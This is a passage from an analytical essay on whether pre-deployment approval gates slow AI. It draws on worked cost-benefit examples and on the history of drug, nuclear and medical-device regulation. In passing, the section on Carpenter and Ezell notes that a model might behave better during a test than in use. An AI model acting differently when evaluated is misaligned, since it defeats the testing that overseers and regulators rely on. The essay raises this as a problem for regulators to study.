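The healthcare firm loses more than half of its gain from AI by upgrading. It would do better to wait for a system with a capability above 4.5, nine times that of the old one, because only then would the extra productivity outweigh the extra risk. Choi's numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real firms, and nobody has measured how closely access follows capability in practice.

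The healthcare firm isn't mistaken about anything, so better identification wouldn't change its decision, but better access controls would. If the firm could use the new system without letting it reach more data, the extra danger would disappear and upgrading would be worthwhile. An accurate description could help by specifying which data a task requires, but somebody would still have to build the controls. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed.

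More deployment isn't always better in this model, because a breach can also hurt people outside the firm. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, a regulator who could control only the amount of deployment would cut the financial firm's deployment from 1.84 to 0.26.

### What an unsure reviewer does

The regulatory half of the reply depends on the assumption that reviewers will restrict a whole class of systems when they can't tell which ones are dangerous. Some will, especially if they expect more blame for a disaster than for a missed opportunity.

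But an unsure reviewer can also approve everything. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, complains that AI systems can enter hospitals and financial markets with little more than the vendor's word and some informal audits, and worries that, without a clear way to authorize particular uses, AI will remain "either under-regulated or dangerously over-deployed". If reviewers would otherwise approve everything, a better test can only reduce deployment, not increase it as it could if they would otherwise refuse everything.

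A worked example shows when each of these happens. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, each of which would produce a benefit of 10 if released. Ten of them are dangerous and would each also cause harm H. Only a test can identify the dangerous ones, and it correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous systems and 90% of the safe ones.

The test passes 81 of the 90 safe systems and 1 of the 10 dangerous ones. The reviewer has three options:

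- Release all 100, for a total of 1,000 − 10H.
- Release the 82 that pass, for a total of 820 − H, before the costs of testing and delay.
- Release none, for a total of 0.

| Harm from each dangerous system (H) | Release all 100 | Release the 82 that pass | Release none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 810 | 0 |
| 50 | 500 | 770 | 0 |
| 300 | −2,000 | 520 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −9,000 | −180 | 0 |

When H is below 20, the gate does worse than open release even if it's free. It wrongly refuses nine safe systems, and the benefits lost from those, plus the ordinary benefits of the dangerous systems, outweigh the harm it prevents. The objection is therefore correct for mild harms.

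When H is between 20 and 100, the gate can do better than open release if testing and delay cost little enough. At H = 50 its advantage before those costs is 270, so it is worth having if they come to less than 2.7 per system, about a quarter of what a system is worth. But the gate reduces deployment, from 100 releases to 82. Society gains because the nine dangerous systems it stops would have done more harm than all 18 unreleased systems would have done good.

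The reply holds only when H is between 100 and 820. In that range, releasing all 100 systems would do more harm than good, so a sensible reviewer without a test would refuse them all. With the test, the reviewer can release 82. Above 820, the one dangerous system that passes the test would do too much damage to justify releasing the others, so the reviewer should refuse all 100.

Delay narrows the range of H in which a gate is worthwhile. Suppose a review takes long enough to destroy 30% of each system's value. The 82 systems are then worth 574 − H, so the gate beats open release only when H is above about 47, up from 20, and beats a complete ban only when H is below 574, down from 820.

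The cutoffs also depend on the quality of the test and the number of dangerous systems, and they again exclude the costs of testing and delay.

| Dangerous systems out of 100 | Accuracy of the test | The gate beats open release when H is above | Without a test, refuse everything when H is above | With the test, refuse everything when H is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 20 | 100 | 820 |
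| 10 | 99% | 11 | 100 | 8,920 |
| 1 | 90% | 120 | 1,000 | 8,920 |
| 10 | 50% | Never useful | 100 | 100 |

Raising a test's accuracy from 90% to 99% makes the range in which testing allows the release of safe systems that would otherwise be held back more than ten times as wide. A test that is no better than a coin toss, like Workado's detector on ordinary text, never helps, because half the safe systems and half the dangerous ones pass. When dangerous systems are rare, release without a gate is more attractive, so the potential harm must be larger to justify a gate. The errors of real tests are also much harder to measure than a flat 10% error rate.

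So identification leads to more deployment only when reviewers would otherwise be inclined to refuse, the test is accurate enough for the size of the harm, and the review doesn't use up the benefit it creates. If any of these conditions fails, a gate may still be a good idea because it prevents harm, but it won't get more systems released.

Safeguards strengthen the reply. In the example, 18 systems fail the test, 9 of them safe and 9 dangerous. Suppose the reviewer can release these with a safeguard that lowers each system's benefit from 10 to 7 and prevents 95% of the harm. At H = 100, the 18 systems then produce benefits of 126 and harm of 45, so releasing them is worthwhile and all 100 systems reach the public. Specific descriptions are most useful here, because the reviewer has to know what is dangerous about a system to choose a safeguard instead of refusing release. Knowing only that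 a system "failed the safety test" is not enough. Knowing that it "can find and exploit flaws in hospital networks" suggests which requests to block and which customers to check.

### Accurate descriptions that lead to refusal

Some accurate descriptions are bad news for a developer. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) have organizations score their AI agents from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on 12 dimensions, such as how sensitive their data is and whether anyone can undo their actions. A single 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier, even if its other eleven scores are 1s and its average is only about 1.2. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that low scores can't cancel out a high one.

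Under this rule, discovering another serious risk can never move an agent to a lower tier. Correcting an exaggerated score can, for example when the organization learns that staff can partly reverse an action it had recorded as irreversible. A more accurate assessment can therefore lower the tier only if the original one overstated the risk. Agents in the high tier face stricter controls, such as third-party checks, but are not automatically banned.

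Saparning proposes a rule that shows more clearly how testing can turn a refusal into an approval. A system is scored from 0 to 100 in five areas, including how reliably people can override it or shut it down. Each score has a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. For safety-critical uses, the bottom of every range must be above the required score.

Suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 75 for human control, and a hospital system scores 80 after a short round of tests, with a range of 70 to 90. The regulator refuses the system because its rule penalizes uncertainty. The developer runs more tests, and the score stays at 80 but the range narrows to between 77 and 83. The regulator now approves the system because there is less uncertainty. If the extra tests had produced a score of 72, the regulator would still have refused the system, but with better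 evidence.

### How much risk is acceptable

Someone still has to decide that the required score is 75. In Saparning's proposal, each jurisdiction sets its own thresholds for each field, so the same system could be legal in one country and illegal in another. Saparning also notes that an organization can follow all of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital.

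In the 100-system example, reviewers could also agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release the 82 systems that passed. Releasing them is worth 220 to a reviewer who puts H at 600, but −180 to one who puts it at 1,000. They may disagree about facts, such as how quickly engineers could repair a power grid after an attack, or about values, such as how to compare a small chance of many deaths with faster medical research. Testing won't settle disagreements about values, but it can keep reviewers from mistaking them for disagreements about what a model can do.

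### Correct names and circular arguments

"Naming" a capability can mean measuring it or choosing a word for it, and several writers focus mainly on the words. Potter (2025), in *Naming is framing*, argues that terms such as "hallucination", "black box" and even "artificial intelligence" hide human responsibility and inflate expectations, and wants AI governance to begin by reforming its language. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) makes a similar complaint about psychological terms. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it said that long conversations could make the model "confused". The paper would call this a statistical change in the model's outputs, and argues that the wrong description led to the wrong ideas about monitoring and success.

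But Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and the paper accepts that this overlaps with the solution a statistical description would have led to, so the wrong word still led to at least part of the right solution. Neither work shows that a poorly chosen word kept a useful system off the market.

Vague wording in a legal standard could cause a system to be wrongly refused. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that "control" sometimes means the general problem of steering AI systems and sometimes a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence. If a law required "adequate control", a developer might install the guardrails and still fail to satisfy a reviewer who had the general problem in mind. Defining the term would prevent that refusal, even though it wouldn't reveal anything new about the system.

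The reply could also become true by definition. If a gate blocks a useful system, a defender can always answer that the reviewers must have misidentified its capabilities, since they would have approved it if they had identified them correctly. If "correctly" just means "in a way that leads to the right decision", no evidence could count against the reply, and it would be useless for deciding whether to set up a gate.

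Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, come close to this when they argue that regulation and innovation are compatible. They treat innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". By that definition, a rule that stops an irresponsible product doesn't stop innovation, whatever the product could do. Castro and other critics of gates use the word in its ordinary sense, so the definition doesn't answer their objection.

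Eguiluz and colleagues also make testable claims, for instance that regulation gives companies legal certainty and makes customers trust their products. One of their examples is aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident in the US or Canada was 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 and is now about 1 in 29 million in the US or EU. This impressive safety record may well have persuaded more people to fly. But the figures don't separate the effect of regulation from that of better engineering, or show how many new aircraft designs the rules delayed.

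To avoid circular reasoning, people have to judge a description's accuracy before they know what the reviewer decided. A description is accurate if it states the task, conditions, level and evidence, and if independent testers who repeat the work get similar results. Researchers can then ask whether reviewers with more accurate descriptions approve more safe systems, or approve them sooner, as the economist Ariel Stern has done for medical devices, though the answer could be no.

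## How much did approval rules slow new drugs and reactors?

Critics of gates have two especially good historical cases. Fewer new drugs came out in the US after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, and nuclear power plants became far more expensive as regulation grew. Other things changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the rules caused.

### What changed in 1962

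In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded in 1938 with a gate that required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had a limited time to refuse the drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

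The 1962 law, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, also required companies to prove that a drug worked. It removed the time limit, gave the FDA control over clinical trials (tests on people), and restricted advertising to effects the FDA accepted as proven. Congress passed it after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the new rules wouldn't have stopped thalidomide.

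Studies of the 1962 law therefore compare a light gate with a heavy one. Under the light gate, the 1938 safety law, companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year. Proposed gates for frontier AI mostly test for hazards, so they resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 one.

### Peltzman's estimate

In the best-known study of the 1962 law, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) counted "new chemical entities", drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the US from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

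The number might have fallen without the law, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would otherwise have introduced. His model assumes that companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, depending on demand, and close part of the gap each year:

new drugs this year = a + bX + cP − kN

X measures prescriptions sold and P measures spending on doctors, both as logarithms of averages centered two years earlier. N is the number of formulas already introduced. Peltzman estimated the other numbers from 1948 to 1962 data and found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year.

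Peltzman's model accounted for nearly all of an earlier drop, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law changed. It then predicted a recovery to an average of 41 a year after 1962. The actual average was 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

Losing those drugs would have mattered little if they didn't work. To find out whether they did, Peltzman looked at sales. He reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors, they would have stopped prescribing the drugs after some experience with them. But the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 held 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman concluded that few had been useless.

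He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never arrived, and saved much less by avoiding bad ones. Including the effect of weaker competition on prices, the net loss by his estimate equaled a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on prescriptions each year.

Peltzman also considered an argument similar to the reply from accurate identification. If buyers distrusted new drugs, the FDA's approval might have increased demand enough to pay for the extra testing. His data show no sign of this. Before the law, new drugs cost about 41% more than older drugs in the same categories, and afterward they cost about 21% more. That drop could be due to chance, but buyers clearly weren't paying a larger premium for drugs that had been proven to work.

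### How much of the fall was due to the law?

Steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works. Many patients get better on their own, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, and Peltzman's method would count it as a good one. Controlled trials are valuable because ordinary experience can't show whether a drug works.

Expert opinion was somewhat more favorable to the law. Peltzman used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to class 8 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. The samples are too small to rule out chance, but a drop is what you'd expect if the law was screening out bad drugs. Peltzman acknowledged that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which matter a lot in judging a safety gate.

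Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected instead, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. But companies might have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and advances in toxicology had made safety testing more elaborate.

All of these would have affected Britain too, so Grabowski and his coauthors used it for comparison. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

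| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, drug research became about six times less productive in the US and nearly three times less productive in Britain. If US productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without American regulation, that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More careful versions of the calculation found that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for over a third of the total increase.

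These estimates may be too low, because British companies that wanted to sell in America also had to meet American rules. After Britain tightened its rules in 1971, British productivity fell by more than half, while US productivity fell by about a quarter. Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much, but a rule that doubles the cost of a new drug still seriously hinders innovation.

### Paying for faster reviews

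Some of the delay came from a shortage of FDA staff to read applications, not from the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees, on the condition that it met targets for finishing reviews. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Congress had by then shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months, while keeping 6 months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

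Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the extreme upper limit of harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years of life. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, notes that this work influenced later efforts to deregulate the FDA, including some during the first Trump administration, when Philipson had a senior White House job.

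The direct evidence on safety is less clear. The General Accounting Office found that companies withdrew 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. But the deadlines may have made approvals less safe. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker, reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were several times as likely to have serious safety problems later as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's group maintained that the pattern survived corrections.

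If Carpenter's group is right, a rushed reviewer approves some drugs whose problems a few more weeks of work would have caught. Therefore, a deadline is safer if the agency also gets the staff to meet it. Harvard Magazine also mentions the worry that an agency that depends on drug companies' fees for its budget has a conflict of interest.

Fees don't always speed up drug approval. Congress introduced them in 2012 for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, but Mulligan reports that the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 after 2017, when a new FDA commissioner made competition a priority and Congress told the agency to review drugs with few competitors first. Mulligan suggests that the earlier fees for new drugs had worked because everyone gained from quicker reviews, whereas quicker approval of generics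 takes money from companies already selling the drug.

### How strict should the standard be?

Even a quick reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever disease it treats. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would do patients the least harm overall. It was far more lenient for pancreatic cancer, at 23.9% to 27.8%, and stricter for prostate cancer, at 1.2% to 1.5%.

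An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the derivation. It assumes that a drug entering a trial is equally likely to work or to be ineffective with side effects. The expected harm is then

½(αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½(βNc₂ + γnNc₂)

N people have the disease. The trial has two groups of n people, one taking the drug and the other a placebo or an existing treatment. Taking a useless drug harms each person by c₁, and going without an effective one harms each person by c₂. A useless drug is approved with probability α, and an effective one is refused with probability β.

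The first pair of terms covers the harm from drugs that don't work, both to patients after a false approval and to the people who take them in the trial. The second pair covers the harm to patients who lose a working drug after a false refusal or wait for one during the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ, the harm from that wait, at 0.00004 for each additional participant.

A stricter standard lowers α but raises β. For a trial of a given size, the total is smallest when the regulator approves every drug whose trial score is at least

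m/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/m

where m is the average score that an effective drug would get. The more harmful a false refusal is compared with a false approval, the lower the passing score.

Montazerhodjat and Lo scored the harm of each disease by adding its deaths to a measure of the disability it causes, then dividing by the number of people who had it or died from it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07, so wrongly refusing a pancreatic cancer drug was about ten times as harmful per person as wrongly approving one. With 1,027 people in each half of the trial, m is about 2.8 and the best passing score is about 0.6, instead of the usual 1.96. A drug that doesn't work then has a 27.9% chance of approval, as the earlier paper reported.

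Suppose companies run 100 trials of this size, 50 of effective drugs and 50 of useless ones. If each false approval counts as 1 unit of harm and each false refusal as 10, the results are as follows.

| Chance of approving a useless drug | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (usual standard) | 1.3 | 9.6 | 97 |
| 27.9% (calculated standard) | 13.9 | 0.6 | 20 |

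The lenient standard lets through many more useless drugs, but does about a fifth as much harm because it rejects so few good ones. This strongly supports the view that reviewers can be too cautious. The prostate cancer result shows that the same method can also support more caution.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The model counts the full burden of the disease as the harm to patients from refusing an effective drug, as if the drug would have cured them, but many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. The model also assumes that half of all drugs work, however lenient the regulator is, but leniency could encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. If only one in ten worked, the best standard for a trial of the same size would fall from about 28% to about 8%.

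Regulators haven't adopted this approach, although the FDA has become more open to the Bayesian methods behind it, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. The agency issued guidance on using these methods for medical devices in 2010, but according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), it didn't issue equivalent guidance for drugs until recently. The first method the drug guidance proposes for designing a trial is to match the usual rate of false approvals, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes. Under that method, a company could use more kinds of evidence, but the regulator wouldn't have to become more lenient for deadlier diseases.

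### Licensing a reactor

Traditionally, a company needed two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a US power reactor. The NRC reviewed the site and preliminary design before granting a construction permit, then reviewed the finished design before granting an operating license. An owner could spend billions of dollars on a plant without knowing whether the NRC would let it operate. In 1989 the NRC added the option of a single combined license and let companies get a site or a standard design approved in advance.

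Applicants pay for the reviewers' time by the hour, but preparing the application can cost much more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its first design for certification. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its technical review in August 2020 and completed the certification in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval. The company's first planned project still collapsed in November 2023, after the expected price of its electricity rose sharply.

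Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia also had long delays and cost overruns after approval. Their owners applied for a combined license in 2008 and received it in 2012, but construction took much longer than the review, and the reactors didn't enter service until 2023 and 2024. The project cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the rise in US nuclear construction costs. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that increase. On recent projects, workers took up to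 13 times as long to complete a given amount of work as the industry expected.

Regulation may also have contributed to the rest. Some supervision exists because a rule requires inspections and paperwork, and a safety requirement that arrives halfway through construction can force a crew to redo finished work, which would show up in the accounts as low productivity. The breakdown is good evidence that regulation was not the only cause, but it can't establish regulation's exact share.

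Comparing countries also helps separate the causes. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs climbed steeply in the US, rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea. All of these countries license reactors, so a licensing requirement doesn't by itself cause steep cost increases. Differences in the content and stability of the rules could still matter, as could South Korea's repeated use of similar designs.

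Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) strongly disputed the analysis. They objected that it included early experimental and demonstration reactors, which could make cost trends misleading, and that it used "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were finished in one night. Overnight costs leave out interest on loans, which is a serious omission when studying delay. If an owner has borrowed $5 billion at 8% interest for a half-built plant, a year's delay adds $400 million in interest, before any further construction costs.

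Recent US reforms are meant to shorten the reviews. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, reduced hourly fees for advanced reactors and set a 25-month schedule for certain new reactors at existing nuclear sites. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, limit the fees it could collect if it ran late, and finish a broad rewrite of its regulations by November 2026.

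Another reform, Part 53, is a set of licensing rules for reactors of many designs. Most of the older rules were written for reactors cooled with ordinary water, so companies with other designs have had to request exemptions or show how the old requirements apply. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to complete the new rules by 2027, and the NRC published its proposal in October 2024.

Reviews have already become quicker. In December 2025, NRC staff completed their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned. But no company has yet finished a power plant licensed under the new deadlines, so nobody knows how much faster reviews will reduce the cost of a working plant.

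### Does the drug comparison fit AI?

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether a regulator like the FDA would work for frontier models. They argue that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet, though they don't consider the problem insoluble. They take no position on whether the FDA itself does more good than harm.

One condition is that the product stays the same. The FDA approves a molecule, and later doses contain the same molecule, so doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. But a company can change an AI model after release by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new software, so the regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. If every update needed approval, the delays that the objection warns about would recur with each one, but if no updates did, the approval could soon apply to a model that no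 longer existed.

A drug also has a defined use. Under the 1962 law, the FDA judges whether a drug does what its manufacturer claims, such as lowering blood pressure. A general-purpose model has no comparable claim to test, and the company that deploys it in a hospital or bank may not have built it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might want to approve some uses separately. But the companies deploying a model often lack the expertise and access to test it as thoroughly as its developer could.

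They worry most about the mismatch in measurement. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, for example, and trials are large enough to estimate how often many side effects occur. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Testers can test the scenarios they imagine, but they may leave out the one that matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

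Some AI tests now have clearer endpoints than this comparison suggests. For example, AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete. But a reviewer still has to estimate how often people would misuse that ability and how much damage they would do, whereas a drug trial can measure benefits and side effects directly in patients.

Those patients also bear most of the risk. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept a dangerous drug, and the calculation by Isakov and colleagues gives weight to that choice. Victims of an AI-assisted attack haven't chosen to accept any risk, and if the possible harm to them is large, the same method yields a stricter standard, even when the model's customers would accept the risk.

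Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs because AI's risks can also cross borders. They also point out that an abandoned drug can be stored safely, but an unreleased model is still worth stealing.

These differences make the drug evidence a poor guide to how much a gate would slow AI. Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision, and those experiments can't finish until people's bodies respond. Testers can run many AI evaluations in days or weeks, so the doubling of drug costs under the 1962 law is not a good reason to expect a gate to double the cost of a model. The comparison would be much closer if regulators required long trials with real users.

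Regulators would also need to know whether companies had carried out the tests. Training a frontier model takes so much computing that data-center operators could help detect unreported projects, but checking what happens inside a company requires people. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish the follow-up studies they promised once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had completed only 26 of 85 such studies.

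The FDA's approval rules took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but companies didn't need approval for most new drugs until 1938, or proof that the drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, for instance by collecting incident reports and improving tests before they require licenses. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

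## Do clear product descriptions speed approval elsewhere?

A company's description of a medical device, airplane or self-driving car helps decide which checks the product has to pass, whereas new drugs all go through much the same approval process. These three industries are therefore a good place to check whether accurate identification speeds approval. But their companies also have a reason to describe products inaccurately, because the wording can put a product on an easier route.

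### How the FDA sorts medical devices

The FDA begins with a device's intended use, the purpose for which the manufacturer sells it. A company may need no review to sell a wrist sensor for counting heartbeats during exercise, but the same sensor becomes a medical device if the company sells it for detecting heart disease. The agency then puts the device in one of three classes by risk.

| Class | Examples | Usual route to market |
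|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, stethoscopes | Usually no review before sale |
| II (moderate risk) | Hearing aids | The company shows that the device is equivalent to one already on sale |
| III (high risk) | Pacemakers, artificial heart valves | Premarket approval, with clinical evidence that the device is safe and works |

The Class II route is the 510(k) process. The company compares its device to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and the FDA checks that the two have the same intended use and comparable technology. The agency typically decides within 90 days, according to *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription Digital Therapeutics*.

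Few applications fail at either gate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* reports that in 2015 the FDA approved 98% of the premarket applications it accepted for review and found 85% of the 510(k) devices equivalent to their predicates. The burden on companies comes mostly from gathering evidence and waiting, and from devices they never submit.

The law used to put a truly new device, one with no predicate, in Class III by default, even if it wasn't very dangerous. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, which lets the FDA place such a device in Class I or II. At first a company had to apply for 510(k) clearance and fail before it could use the route, but since 2012 companies have been able to apply directly.

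When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it defines a new type of device and publishes the requirements for it. Later products of that type can use the 510(k) process, with the first one as their predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* gives several AI examples, including software that looks for lesions during a colonoscopy. The FDA defined the category for the first AI pathology product broadly, as software that gives the user information about the presence, location and characteristics of medically important areas in an image. If the agency had limited the category to one kind of cancer, software for another kind might have needed its own De Novo request.

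The De Novo route comes close to what the reply describes. Once someone has named a type of product and listed what it must do, the next company has an easier time. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) describes the route as promising for innovators and less burdensome than what they would otherwise face.

But a company can also change its description to suit its evidence. *Left to Their Own Devices* criticizes the FDA's handling of a magnetic brain-stimulation device made by Neuronetics. After a randomized trial failed to show that the device worked, the company searched the results for a narrower use that seemed more promising, and got the device onto the market for that use through De Novo. The narrower description is more precise, but the evidence for it is weaker, because a useless treatment will often appear to help some group of patients by chance. If a company checks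 20 separate groups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### The cost of being first

The best evidence on whether clarity speeds approval is Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). It found that the first high-risk device in a category spent 34% longer in review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. According to an earlier version in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), the data cover 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and that went through premarket approval. The FDA had sorted them into 249 product codes, which are narrow categories such as drug-coated stents or silicone breast implants.

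This delay is surprising, because a regulator has good reason to hurry the first product in a category, when patients have no alternative. The FDA does seem to do this with drugs. In Stern's data on 693 drugs, each step back in the order of entry added about 2% to the approval time. To explain why devices are different, Stern models approval time as

approval time = usual time for a similar application + D

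where D is an extra delay that applies only to the earliest products in a category. The usual time depends on things like the year, the medical specialty, the company's experience with the FDA and whether the device qualified for priority review. If D is large enough, it outweighs the regulator's wish to hurry.

Stern put the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of the $94 million average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. Small companies find this hardest to afford, which may be why private firms with revenues under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones.

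The delay may occur because reviewers don't understand the new technology, or because nobody has settled what the application should contain or how the FDA will judge it. Stern could separate these explanations because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a device whose technology it already knows. In 1984, the agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to correct a dangerous heart rhythm. From 1997, it gave new codes to some defibrillators with changed designs, such as two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first devices in these codes were delayed like the first devices in other new codes, although reviewers had more than a decade of experience with defibrillators. Once Stern accounted for whether a device had a new code, also accounting for whether its technology was new did not explain approval times any better.

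Stern then looked at what happened when the FDA published its criteria. Drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, reached the agency in 2002. The FDA didn't publish formal guidance on how it would evaluate them until 2008, after five had been submitted and four approved. Across nine types of device with similar histories, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* lists separate estimates for four types from a 2015 version of the study: 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, 5.5 for other stents in blood vessels, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves.

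Clear criteria therefore benefit an industry a great deal, but no single company has much reason to help develop them. If five products follow the first one and each saves 6.1 months, their makers save about 30 months in total. The company that went first gets none of that benefit and has helped its competitors.

### Other explanations for faster device approvals

Stern's results support part of the reply, but the FDA guidance clarified what the regulator wanted, not what any particular device could do. A company that knows the criteria also knows which facts about its device to report, but the study is still better evidence for publishing standards than for describing products more accurately. In the defibrillator case, a new code presumably described the changed design better than the old one, yet the devices under it took longer to approve.

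The fall in approval times may also have other causes. The FDA published guidance only after it had approved several devices of the same type, so reviewers had more experience. Congress introduced fees for device reviews in 2002, which may have sped up reviews in general. Stern's data include only devices that the FDA approved. If the guidance persuaded companies with weak evidence not to apply, the average time would have fallen even if the agency had worked no faster. Without data on unapproved devices, the study also can't show whether clearer criteria led to more approvals.

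The strictness of the approval requirements also matters. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of device but not others. Among the affected types, there were more new technologies, of higher quality, and more companies entered the market. The biggest gains were among smaller and less experienced firms. Prices fell for procedures that used the devices. The descriptions of these devices hadn't improved when the rules changed, so lighter requirements can increase innovation without clearer descriptions. But the FDA might not have loosened the rules if it hadn't already learned from years of use what the devices did.

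Testing may still be worthwhile because it gives buyers information. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality Information* compares medical devices in the US and the EU, where the requirements were less strict. Tests delay products and make them more expensive to launch, but they also help doctors learn which ones are good. The data suggested that doctors learned useful information from the stricter US tests. In the fitted economic model, US requirements were about as strict as they should be, and the EU would have gained from more testing. This supports the sixth premise of the reply well, that a gate supplies information buyers would otherwise lack, but it doesn't show that a gate makes products arrive sooner.

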